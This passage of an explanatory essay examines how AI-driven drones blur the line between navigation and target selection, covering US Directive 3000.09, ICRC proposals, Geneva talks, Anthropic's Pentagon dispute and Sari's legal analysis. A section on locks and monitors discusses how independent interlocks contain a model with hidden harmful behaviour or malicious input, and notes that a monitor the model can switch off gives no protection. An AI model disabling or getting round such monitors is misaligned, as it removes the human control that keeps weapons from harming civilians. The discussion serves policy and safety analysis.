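4. The drone makes only the first movement. New images arrive, and the cycle starts again.

The drone's movement in step 4 changes the images the model receives in the next step 1. If the target goes behind a building and the model sends the drone to the wrong side, the new images don't show the target, and later guesses get worse. The developers therefore trained the model partly on the consequences of its own flying. In that stage of training, they adjusted only the network that plans movement, but they rewarded it for locating the target well, along with avoiding collisions and keeping a suitable distance. This taught the drone to fly in ways that help it recognise the target.

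*UAV-Track VLA* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its model outputs the target's position relative to the drone together with the drone's next 25 movements. It expresses these movements as changes in position and heading, instead of the usual speed commands, to match how it describes the target.

In an older drone, a recognition program might pass a message such as "lorry, 200 metres north-east" to a flight program. *CosFly-VLA* produces the bounding box and the flight path at the same time from the same representation, with no such message in between. An engineer can still read the outputs and cut off any of them, but there is no longer a point at which recognition has finished and flying has not yet begun.

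This evidence has limits. The developers tested *CosFly-VLA* in simulation. Its flying determined what it saw next, but they gave it a correct record of where the drone and the target had been, so it never had to work from its own wrong guesses about the target. Its success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, an earlier model for controlling robots, on city maps it had trained on, but only 2 points higher on new maps. *CosFly-VLA* carries no weapon, and its instructions specify whom to follow. Its design is also not inevitable. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes systems that use large AI models but keep explicit interfaces between perception, reasoning, planning and control. Governments could require those interfaces in armed drones.

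An interface would make the system easier to inspect, but the route would still affect the strike. Even a drone built from entirely separate parts can show the pilot only what its camera has passed over.

### Two routes and one careful person

An invented example shows how much the route can matter. A drone can take a northern or a southern route through a district, with ten vehicles along each. The northern route has nine military vehicles and one civilian vehicle, and the southern route has five of each. The drone picks one vehicle at random from its route and shows it to a person, who approves strikes on all military vehicles and, by mistake, on 20% of civilian ones.

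The chance of a civilian strike is the chance that the machine shows a civilian vehicle, multiplied by the chance that the person wrongly approves it.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vehicle shown is civilian | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the person approves a civilian vehicle | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on each flight | 2% | 10% |
| Civilian strikes as a share of all strikes | about 2% | about 17% |

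The risk on each flight is five times as high in the south, although a person approved every strike and was equally careful on both routes. The last row shows an even larger gap. On average, a hundred northern flights produce 92 strikes, two of them on civilian vehicles, while a hundred southern flights produce only 60 strikes, ten of them on civilian vehicles. To bring the southern risk down to 2%, the person would have to cut wrong approvals from 20% to 4%.

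This case passes one test for a sound division of tasks. The person rejects four out of five civilian vehicles, so the machine has not made the person's answer predictable regardless of the facts. But the machine determined the mix of vehicles the person had to judge, and that mix multiplied the harm by five.

The example shows that route choice can be a consequential decision even when it looks like navigation. A human navigator who chose the southern route would have created the same risk, so this isn't evidence that machines choose routes badly. But a human commander might know that the southern road passes a market, and would have to answer for sending the drone there. A route planner that compares only fuel and time would treat the two roads as equivalent.

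Giving the route back to a person may not help, because the drone is often flying to find out what is there, and nobody knows the mix in advance. Telling the person what the drone has found overall would help more. Someone who knows that half the vehicles in the south are civilian might demand better evidence before approving anything, but the fixed 20% in the example rules out that adjustment.

Choosing vehicles at random is also unrealistic, since a real system would be designed to show the most likely targets. Suppose better sorting on the southern route cuts the chance of showing a civilian vehicle from 50% to 20%. The remaining civilian vehicles are the ones that look most military, so they may fool the person as well. If the person wrongly approves 60% of them, the risk is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, which is slightly worse than showing vehicles at random. Sorting would help if the rate of wrong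 approvals were low enough, but a person's error rate on ordinary vehicles may not apply to the ones a machine selects.

A similar problem arises when the office agent looks for duplicate invoices. If it searches one-off purchases, most matches may be real duplicates, but if it searches monthly rent invoices for identical amounts, most may be legitimate. A user who checks both lists with the same care will delete more good records from the rent list.

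### Locks, limits and monitors

Engineers have a strong reply to the argument from integration, which is to put the boundary outside the model. Even if one network thoroughly mixes recognition with flying, its output still has to travel down a wire to reach the weapon, and an engineer can put a lock on that wire.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish a model from the software around it, which controls its tools, credentials and approvals. They argue that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures, with interlocks that block an action unless some condition holds, may deserve more trust than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and accounts. Even when one model handles several tasks, the permissions for those tasks can be kept separate in the software around it.

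Shneiderman describes interlocks that have worked this way for years. A jet engine's reverse thrust can engage only when a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. A hospital pump lets patients give themselves pain medicine, but blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours, whatever the patient's reasons for squeezing the trigger.

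For an armed drone, three such devices are the most relevant:

- **A separate release mechanism.** The weapon's firing circuit stays open until it receives a coded command from the pilot's console. The model has no access to the code and no other electrical path to the weapon.
- **A geographic limit.** A small program compares the drone's position, or the proposed point of impact, with a map of permitted areas, and blocks any command that falls outside them.
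- **An independent run-time monitor.** While the drone is flying, a separate program checks each command from the model against fixed rules. If a command breaks one, the monitor substitutes a simple safe action, such as climbing and returning to base.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) also supports monitoring during operation. It concluded that establishing trustworthiness at the design stage is essential but insufficient, and that people or other machines must be able to tell whether a system in use is still working within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it isn't.

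If engineers build these devices well, a model with a fault, a hidden harmful behavior or a malicious instruction in its input still cannot fire without the pilot's code. An engineer can establish this by examining a small circuit, without understanding the large network, and it remains true in situations that nobody foresaw. The devices therefore meet the third condition for a sound line, that the system stays on its side, at least for the action behind the lock.

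The protection depends on the device being independent of the model. A geographic limit that takes the drone's position from the model will repeat the model's mistakes, and a monitor that the model can switch off offers no protection. The condition must also be something a simple device can measure, such as weight on the landing gear. A monitor that could tell whether a lorry is civilian would need its own recognition system, which would make its own errors.

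In the route example, adding a perfect release lock to the southern flight would leave the chance of a civilian strike at 10%, because a person approved every strike and the lock opened each time as intended. The lock controls only the release, so it has no effect on which vehicle appears on the screen.

A geographic limit can take effect earlier in the process. If commanders know that the southern road is full of civilian traffic, they can close it to the drone, which reduces the risk to the 2% on the northern route. Of the three devices, this one does the most to constrain the choice of what to present, but it works only where somebody knew about the danger and drew the map accordingly.

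Monitors can also help a little with selection. A designer could require the drone to show all ten vehicles on its route, with a record of where the camera pointed, and have a monitor block any strike request that didn't include both. The person could then compare the candidates and ask for another look. But the record would cover only the route the drone took. To learn what was on the other road, someone would have to send a second drone, or make the first one fly a fixed pattern over the whole district before it followed anything. Either would take time, which may be scarce if the launcher is about to move.

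Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button is not proof of effective control, and Shneiderman likewise regards interlocks as helpful but insufficient without further design and monitoring. The difficulty is that a circuit can block a shot, which is a single event, but a one-sided search consists of many turns of the aircraft and the camera, each harmless. Before a monitor could block such a search, somebody would have to define a fair search of that district.

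## How military rules separate movement from the use of force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons places heavy requirements on machines that choose what to attack, but very few on how machines travel or where they search.

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets once activated. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

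A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile in, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Flying to the area and searching it are not part of either definition. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a scout drone that searches a town and passes its findings to an armed aircraft.

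Small changes to the drone that hunts missile launchers would move it from one category to another:

| What the drone does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carries no weapon, searches and sends video | Outside the directive | No |
| Finds a launcher, waits for the pilot to select it, then times the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks three launchers in a convoy that the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
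| Attacks any launcher of a given model inside a set area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Does the same while the pilot watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under a defensive exemption |

### What counts as choosing a target

The convoy differs from "any launcher of a given model" because a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a model of tank. The same distinction applies to the Air Force's YFQ-44A, which can fire within parameters that a pilot has set. The pilot has selected the targets if the parameters specify one flight of enemy aircraft, but the drone selects them if the parameters specify any aircraft of a certain type within a mapped area. In the second case the weapon is autonomous, even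 though a pilot set the parameters.

The definition is less helpful when the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for a mistake. The drones would have to search again, and where they searched would affect which tanks they attacked.

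Some ordinary missiles fly to where the target ought to be, switch on a seeker and lock on to what they find. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if military procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Hitting the target the operator chose therefore depends partly on navigation, since a missile in the wrong place may lock on to something else. Careful procedures are a reasonable safeguard for a missile that flies for a few minutes and searches once, but they give less assurance for a drone that plans its own search for several hours.

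Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how the military intends to use it, so two identical aircraft can be classified differently. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The directive forbids commanders to operate or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But this safeguard is an order to commanders, and a software setting may be the only technical barrier between semi-autonomous and autonomous use.

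### Human judgment and the senior review

Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the word deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. Human judgment here covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control.

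US policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. In June 2026, a Defense Department official used the kind of loose language Horowitz warned about, telling NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon may keep a human in the loop in practice, but it could stop doing so without changing the policy.

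The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a senior review, which takes place twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

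At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for more input. At the second review, reviewers look for evidence from realistic tests, proof that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour, and a plan to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment or targets requires a new review.

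Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they fire only at objects and defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against fast or massed attacks. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, but a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

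The first exemption matters most for task-level delegation. A drone that finds forty vehicles and shows its pilot only three does not need the senior review, however much its filtering shapes the pilot's choice. It must still pass tests and a legal review, and its screen must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's. But senior officials do not have to explicitly check the risks to non-targets. In the hypothetical case of the two roads, the drone would count as semi-autonomous on either one, even though the southern route made a civilian strike five times as likely.

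The directive explains what the Pentagon permits and why, but not whether a tired pilot examines the image before pressing the button, or how often reviewers reject a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Congress is better placed to find out, because the Pentagon must report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns these weapons raise.

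### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

The Pentagon's line closely resembles the ICRC's, since the ICRC's critical functions are also selecting and attacking targets. They differ on how to treat weapons that perform those functions themselves. Under the Pentagon's directive, most such weapons go to senior officials, who may approve them. In its *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the ICRC asked governments to ban some of these weapons and set fixed limits on the rest.

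The ICRC focuses on how an autonomous weapon is triggered. A person switches it on, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, the set of conditions it uses to identify targets. The person does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any designed or used to attack people.

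It would limit other autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target, such as objects that are military by nature. It would also limit how long they could operate, over what area and on what scale, and would allow them only in suitable situations, such as places without civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

The limits on area, time and situation apply to movement. A rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians would keep an autonomous drone off the southern road even before it found any vehicles. The directive requires the time and area to match what the commander intends, so a commander who intends a drone to roam over a whole province can satisfy it. The ICRC wants the law to limit what commanders may intend. The ICRC's approach is a more convincing way to protect the decision to use force, because it treats the drone's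 route as part of that decision.

Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, would put many lawful targets beyond their reach. A civilian lorry carrying missiles, for example, is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it. The ICRC's limits would also do little about a semi-autonomous drone that shows its pilot a poor selection of vehicles, because they apply to autonomous weapons.

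### Why governments disagree

The legal argument for having people decide when to use force is that the law of war places duties on them. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both judgements depend on conditions at the time. A target profile written in the morning won't cover a school bus that parks beside the launcher in the afternoon, unless whoever wrote it anticipated that and the sensors can detect the bus. The argument from predictability rests on the same problem, since the longer and farther a weapon operates alone, the less the person who launched it can know about what it will encounter.

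Supporters of the argument from dignity think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Better sensors therefore cannot answer their objection. But they have to accept that if the machine did make fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. The argument also has little force against a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles or empty vehicles.

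Military planners stress jamming and speed. Most drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can cut. If a person must select each target and the link fails, the drone can go home, attack a target selected earlier or select one itself. Going home may mean losing the battle. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, adds that one small attack drone can need three to six people to operate it, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". This is a serious objection to requiring a person to approve every strike. It is a much weaker objection to limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, because those limits do not need a radio link.

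The US government also argues, in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible for guidance, since a missile that steers itself is more likely to hit the right building. But a semi-autonomous weapon may already use such guidance, so the general claim about accuracy does not justify removing the person from target selection. The government would need to show that a machine choosing the targets does less harm than a person choosing them with the same sensors and guidance.

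### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have a draft, and a separate law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to US policy.

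The memorandum does not specify how the Pentagon should change the definitions. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that a person can monitor and correct could meet that definition without human approval for each strike. This would be compatible with the present directive, which already allows supervised autonomous weapons, but it gives little reason to expect that the revision will require such approval.

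Outside experts have also suggested changes. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon explain how tightly an operator must define a target group and where AI agents that plan military operations fit within its rules. CSIS recommends extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that commands weapons. It argues that a program may choose targets for hundreds of drones while officials still look for autonomy in each individual drone.

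The CSIS proposal would be an improvement for integrated systems because it would apply wherever the software makes the decision. But it would leave a large gap, since it keeps the condition that the system selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator". If a program picks a target and an officer clicks "approve" five seconds later, the officer has intervened, so the program would still fall outside the definition.

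Congress has considered putting more of the policy into law. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill did not specify what human judgment would involve. The incident reports could be more valuable than repeating that phrase, because they would give Congress some evidence of what happens when these weapons are used.

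The Pentagon is setting up a command to use these weapons on a large scale. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. It may therefore start work under a directive that the president has already ordered the Pentagon to replace.

### The talks in Geneva

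International rules would matter because the directive binds only the US military. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any government can block a proposal.

An expert group has been drafting possible rules, including a negotiating text dated 5 June 2026. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, described the November review conference as a chance for governments to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement. The group's 2025 drafts covered weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. They also proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, similar to the ICRC's.

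In October, before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution the same month. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

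The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding (日本時事新聞 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). The convention has 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), most of which probably wanted more than they got.

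The existing law of war, including the duty to verify targets, applies to every attack. But governments have not agreed on specific limits to what a machine may select as a target, or to how long and how far it may search before it strikes, so for now each military sets its own.

### Anthropic's attempt to set the line by contract

A company that supplies AI to the military can also try to limit how its models are used. Anthropic's terms included safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the two safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented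 coercive actions" against the company.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier out of its contracts, and Anthropic went to court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

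The Pentagon's best argument is that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for the use of force. A military with five suppliers might also have to work with five definitions of an autonomous weapon, and a supplier could withdraw its model in the middle of a war. Anthropic's side also has a good argument. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after a review, leaves "appropriate" judgment undefined and can change on a president's order. Apart from setting its own limits, a supplier has no binding way to keep its product from being used in ways it considers unsafe.

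NSPM-11 sided firmly with the Pentagon. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military relies on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not explicitly mention such limits, but a contract that forbids a use could well count as preventing it.

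Even if Anthropic had kept both safeguards, the one on weapons would have let Claude do most of the work of targeting. NOTUS reports that US forces have used models like Claude to analyse data and identify likely targets. Using a model this way doesn't make a weapon fully autonomous if a person then decides what to strike.

A supplier would also struggle to check whether the military was keeping to their agreement. Suppose a model identifies vehicle 14 as a probable missile launcher. The weapon is semi-autonomous if that output goes to a pilot who decides whether to attack, and autonomous if it goes straight to a missile. The output could be identical in both cases, and only someone who can inspect the military's own software and wiring would know where it went.

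## Target selection as a series of decisions

Armed forces select a target through many smaller decisions, and software now contributes to most of them. By the time a pilot has to decide about vehicle 14, people and software have already ruled out almost everything else in the area. Military rules, however, tend to treat selecting a target as one act, which either an operator or a weapon performs.

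The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting applies when there is time to put a target into a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan but still matter to the commander's objectives. Because the difference is the time available, either form can involve fixed or moving targets. For example, planners may have time to include a launcher that changes position every night but learn of a building too late to include it.

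### The six phases of a planned attack

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes NATO's version of the process, the joint targeting cycle. Its deliberate form has six phases.

| Phase | What people decide | Who decides | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | Which kinds of target may enter the process, and what nobody may attack | NATO's governing council and the joint force commander | Little, as far as public accounts show |
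| 2. Target development | Whether an object matters, whether the evidence is good enough and whether an attack would be lawful | Analysts, legal advisers and a validation board | Detects objects, matches them to profiles and cross-checks sources |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon would work, and how much civilian harm to expect | Planners and legal advisers | Helps planners analyse intelligence and compare options |
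| 4. Commander's decision | Which targets to attack, and in what order | The joint force commander | Reportedly ranks targets |
| 5. Execution | Whether the object in view is the approved target | The unit making the attack | Recognises and tracks objects, and guides weapons |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked | Commanders and analysts | Some defensive guns check their own hits |

Much of the narrowing happens in the second phase. Suppose analysts notice a possible missile launcher in satellite images. They locate it, work out what it does for the enemy and put it on a list of candidates. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. In a validation review, reviewers then decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether striking it would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. If the commander later approves the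 attack, the crew must still confirm that the vehicle in front of them is the one on the list, a step called positive identification.

Mistakes in the second phase can go uncorrected through all the later phases. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

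Software has also made the most visible difference in this phase. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares separate sources, for example to confirm that a suspicious phone is at a particular address. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Those figures reflect how much work the software has taken over, but not whether 20 people catch as many errors as 2,000 did. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command now uses Maven.

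Ranking targets may be the next decision to be automated. In a press report excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a defence official said that the military might give a list of targets to a generative AI system, the kind behind chatbots, and ask which to strike first. People would vet the answer. Judging how far to trust a piece of intelligence is harder to automate, because it usually depends on context that nobody has written down as a rule. According to Sari, no existing system automates all of target selection.

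### When the target cannot wait

Suppose the launcher drives out of a tunnel during a mission and may fire within minutes. The staff have no time for lists and boards, so they compress the same decisions into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

A drone or an analyst finds something that may be worth attacking, such as a mobile launcher. They fix it by establishing where it is and gathering enough information to identify it, then track it so that nobody confuses it with another vehicle. At the "target" step, an officer with authority to approve the attack considers the rules of engagement and the expected civilian harm. If the officer approves, a crew engages the launcher. Others then collect evidence of the result and judge whether to attack again.

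Software can do much of the finding, fixing and tracking, and it is moving towards the officer's part of the work. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool that would suggest what to strike but not order the strike. An officer would still have to approve it, but may have little time to decide. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations they cannot fully audit "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". If a recommendation draws on six sources, that allows fifteen seconds to check each one.

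Tracking is the step that matters most for the line between steering and deciding. An officer approves an attack on one particular vehicle, and the approval is valid only while a person or system keeps track of that vehicle. If the drone loses a launcher behind a warehouse during a wide turn and picks up a similar lorry on the other side, the approval does not cover the lorry. Norway's military manual requires troops who lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify that person again. Flying to keep a target in view is therefore part of checking the target, even though a list of tasks would put it under navigation.

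### What counts as selecting

Sari therefore argues that a target is selected through a process of narrowing rather than at any single moment. The process begins with a large pool of people and objects, and successive filters remove most of them. Some filters are political, such as the council's decision about which kinds of target to allow. Others concern military value, the quality of the intelligence, the law, or how an attack would look to the public.

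This makes autonomous weapons hard to define. The UN negotiating text of 5 June 2026 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. It excludes any system when the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Governments argued for years over the verbs and over whether to join them with "and" or "or". Those who prefer "or" fear that if a weapon must do all three to count, a military could escape the rules by having somebody rubber-stamp each target.

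Sari takes that concern seriously but thinks "or" is the wrong way to address it. If a person does all the identifying or all the selecting, that person has in effect chosen the target, and the weapon only carries out the choice. He would drop "identify" and use "select" for the whole process of narrowing down to a target. Governments could then ask which tasks people complete before launch and which the weapon performs afterwards.

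This is a better question than whether a human was involved, but it doesn't close the loophole by itself. Sari would also keep the exclusion for targets that people determine, and hastily approving a target might count as determining it.

### The four parts of verifying a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. The rule also binds countries outside the treaty as customary law. Sari divides this duty of target verification into four parts:

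1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. legal characterisation, which means deciding whether a thing of this kind, in these circumstances, is a lawful target; and
4. identifying the individual target, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the earlier work was about.

The last part is the most important for autonomous weapons. Agreement that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the shape on the camera is a launcher and not a lorry. The duty applies to the actual object and continues until the attack. In a planned attack, positive identification completes it.

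Sari concludes from this that nobody can fully fulfil the duty when they switch on a weapon that finds its own targets, because there is no particular vehicle to verify at that moment. The operator can decide what kinds of things the weapon may attack, but either the weapon or a person has to do the rest later.

Sari compares two configurations. One is based on Israel's Harpy, which flies to a set area, detects radar signals and compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars. It dives at a radar that matches and abandons the attack if the radar switches off. The other is based on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets visually. In standard use a pilot assigns each bomb a target, but Sari assumes a wider mission in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery in unknown positions.

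| Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-type weapon with the wider mission |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People build the signal library, and the weapon listens for signals | People build the target profiles, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon tests each signal | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon tests each object |
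| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon can adjust the profiles |
| Identifying the individual target | The weapon matches one signal and strikes | The weapon picks among several matches, tracks one and confirms it |

The tables of duties look alike, but the second weapon has to do much more. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by the signal that makes it one. The second weapon relies on learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target. It must also keep track of the chosen target from detection to impact. If it can revise its own target profiles, it is no longer just applying a legal category that people fixed in advance. The drone that hunts missile launchers by camera has the same difficulties.

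States disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires that an object be more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the threshold should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

A weapon's accuracy alone cannot meet such a standard. Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies 90% of launchers and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for launchers. It searches two areas with 1,000 vehicles each.

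| | Area with few launchers | Area with many launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 40 | 400 |
| Launchers matched | 36 | 360 |
| Other vehicles wrongly matched | 48 | 30 |
| Chance that a match is a launcher | 43% | 92% |

With no other information, a match in the first area would fail even Norway's test, while the same match in the second area would pass easily. Whoever chooses the search area therefore helps determine whether the weapon can verify a target. The software's threshold also has to depend on the area, so it cannot be fixed at the factory.

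### Sari's disagreement with the Red Cross

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. A machine may do technical work, but deciding whether something is a military objective takes judgement about context that no general target profile can capture. Since nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, people have to make this assessment beforehand for every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it operates. The ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration are meant to make such an assessment realistic.

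Sari replies that this asks people to verify a target before there is one. If the law reserved every part of verification to humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not, so Sari thinks they should give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. The treaty puts the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack but does not prescribe the instruments they use. A weapon that holds its fire when a match is too weak implements the legal rule that an object counts as civilian in case of doubt.

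He argues that if a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. But if waiting would destroy the military advantage, a good enough machine could lawfully carry out all four parts.

The same timing problem affects the rule against excessive civilian harm. Nobody can weigh the harm from a strike on a launcher without knowing which launcher it is and what is next to it. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its information back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which current AI does not do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, which would keep it out of many battles.

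Sari's point about timing is hard to answer for a drone that roams over a province, but it is weaker for a weapon confined to a small, well-known area. Someone who sends a Harpy-like weapon for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships may have done everything feasible before launch, even without knowing which ship it will hit. The ICRC's practical limits therefore remain useful despite the criticism, because they create the conditions in which checks made in advance can be reliable. Sari's argument also addresses only what the law would permit. Testing is needed to determine whether a particular weapon is good enough, and the result could differ from one search area to the next.

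### Why software that only advises is not a weapon

Most of the AI now used in the targeting cycle is in decision-support systems. In the military definitions that Sari surveys, a weapon is something designed or intended to kill, injure or damage. Sensors and control computers are part of a weapon system if they directly enable the weapon to work. With a decision-support system, a person makes at least one decision between the system's output and an explosion.

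Oddly, the Harpy is a weapon and software that reduces forty vehicles to three is not, although the software may have more influence over what the military attacks. The Harpy does a narrow kind of sorting at the very end of the process. People who use the software must still obey the law on attacks, but the rules for weapons do not automatically apply to it.

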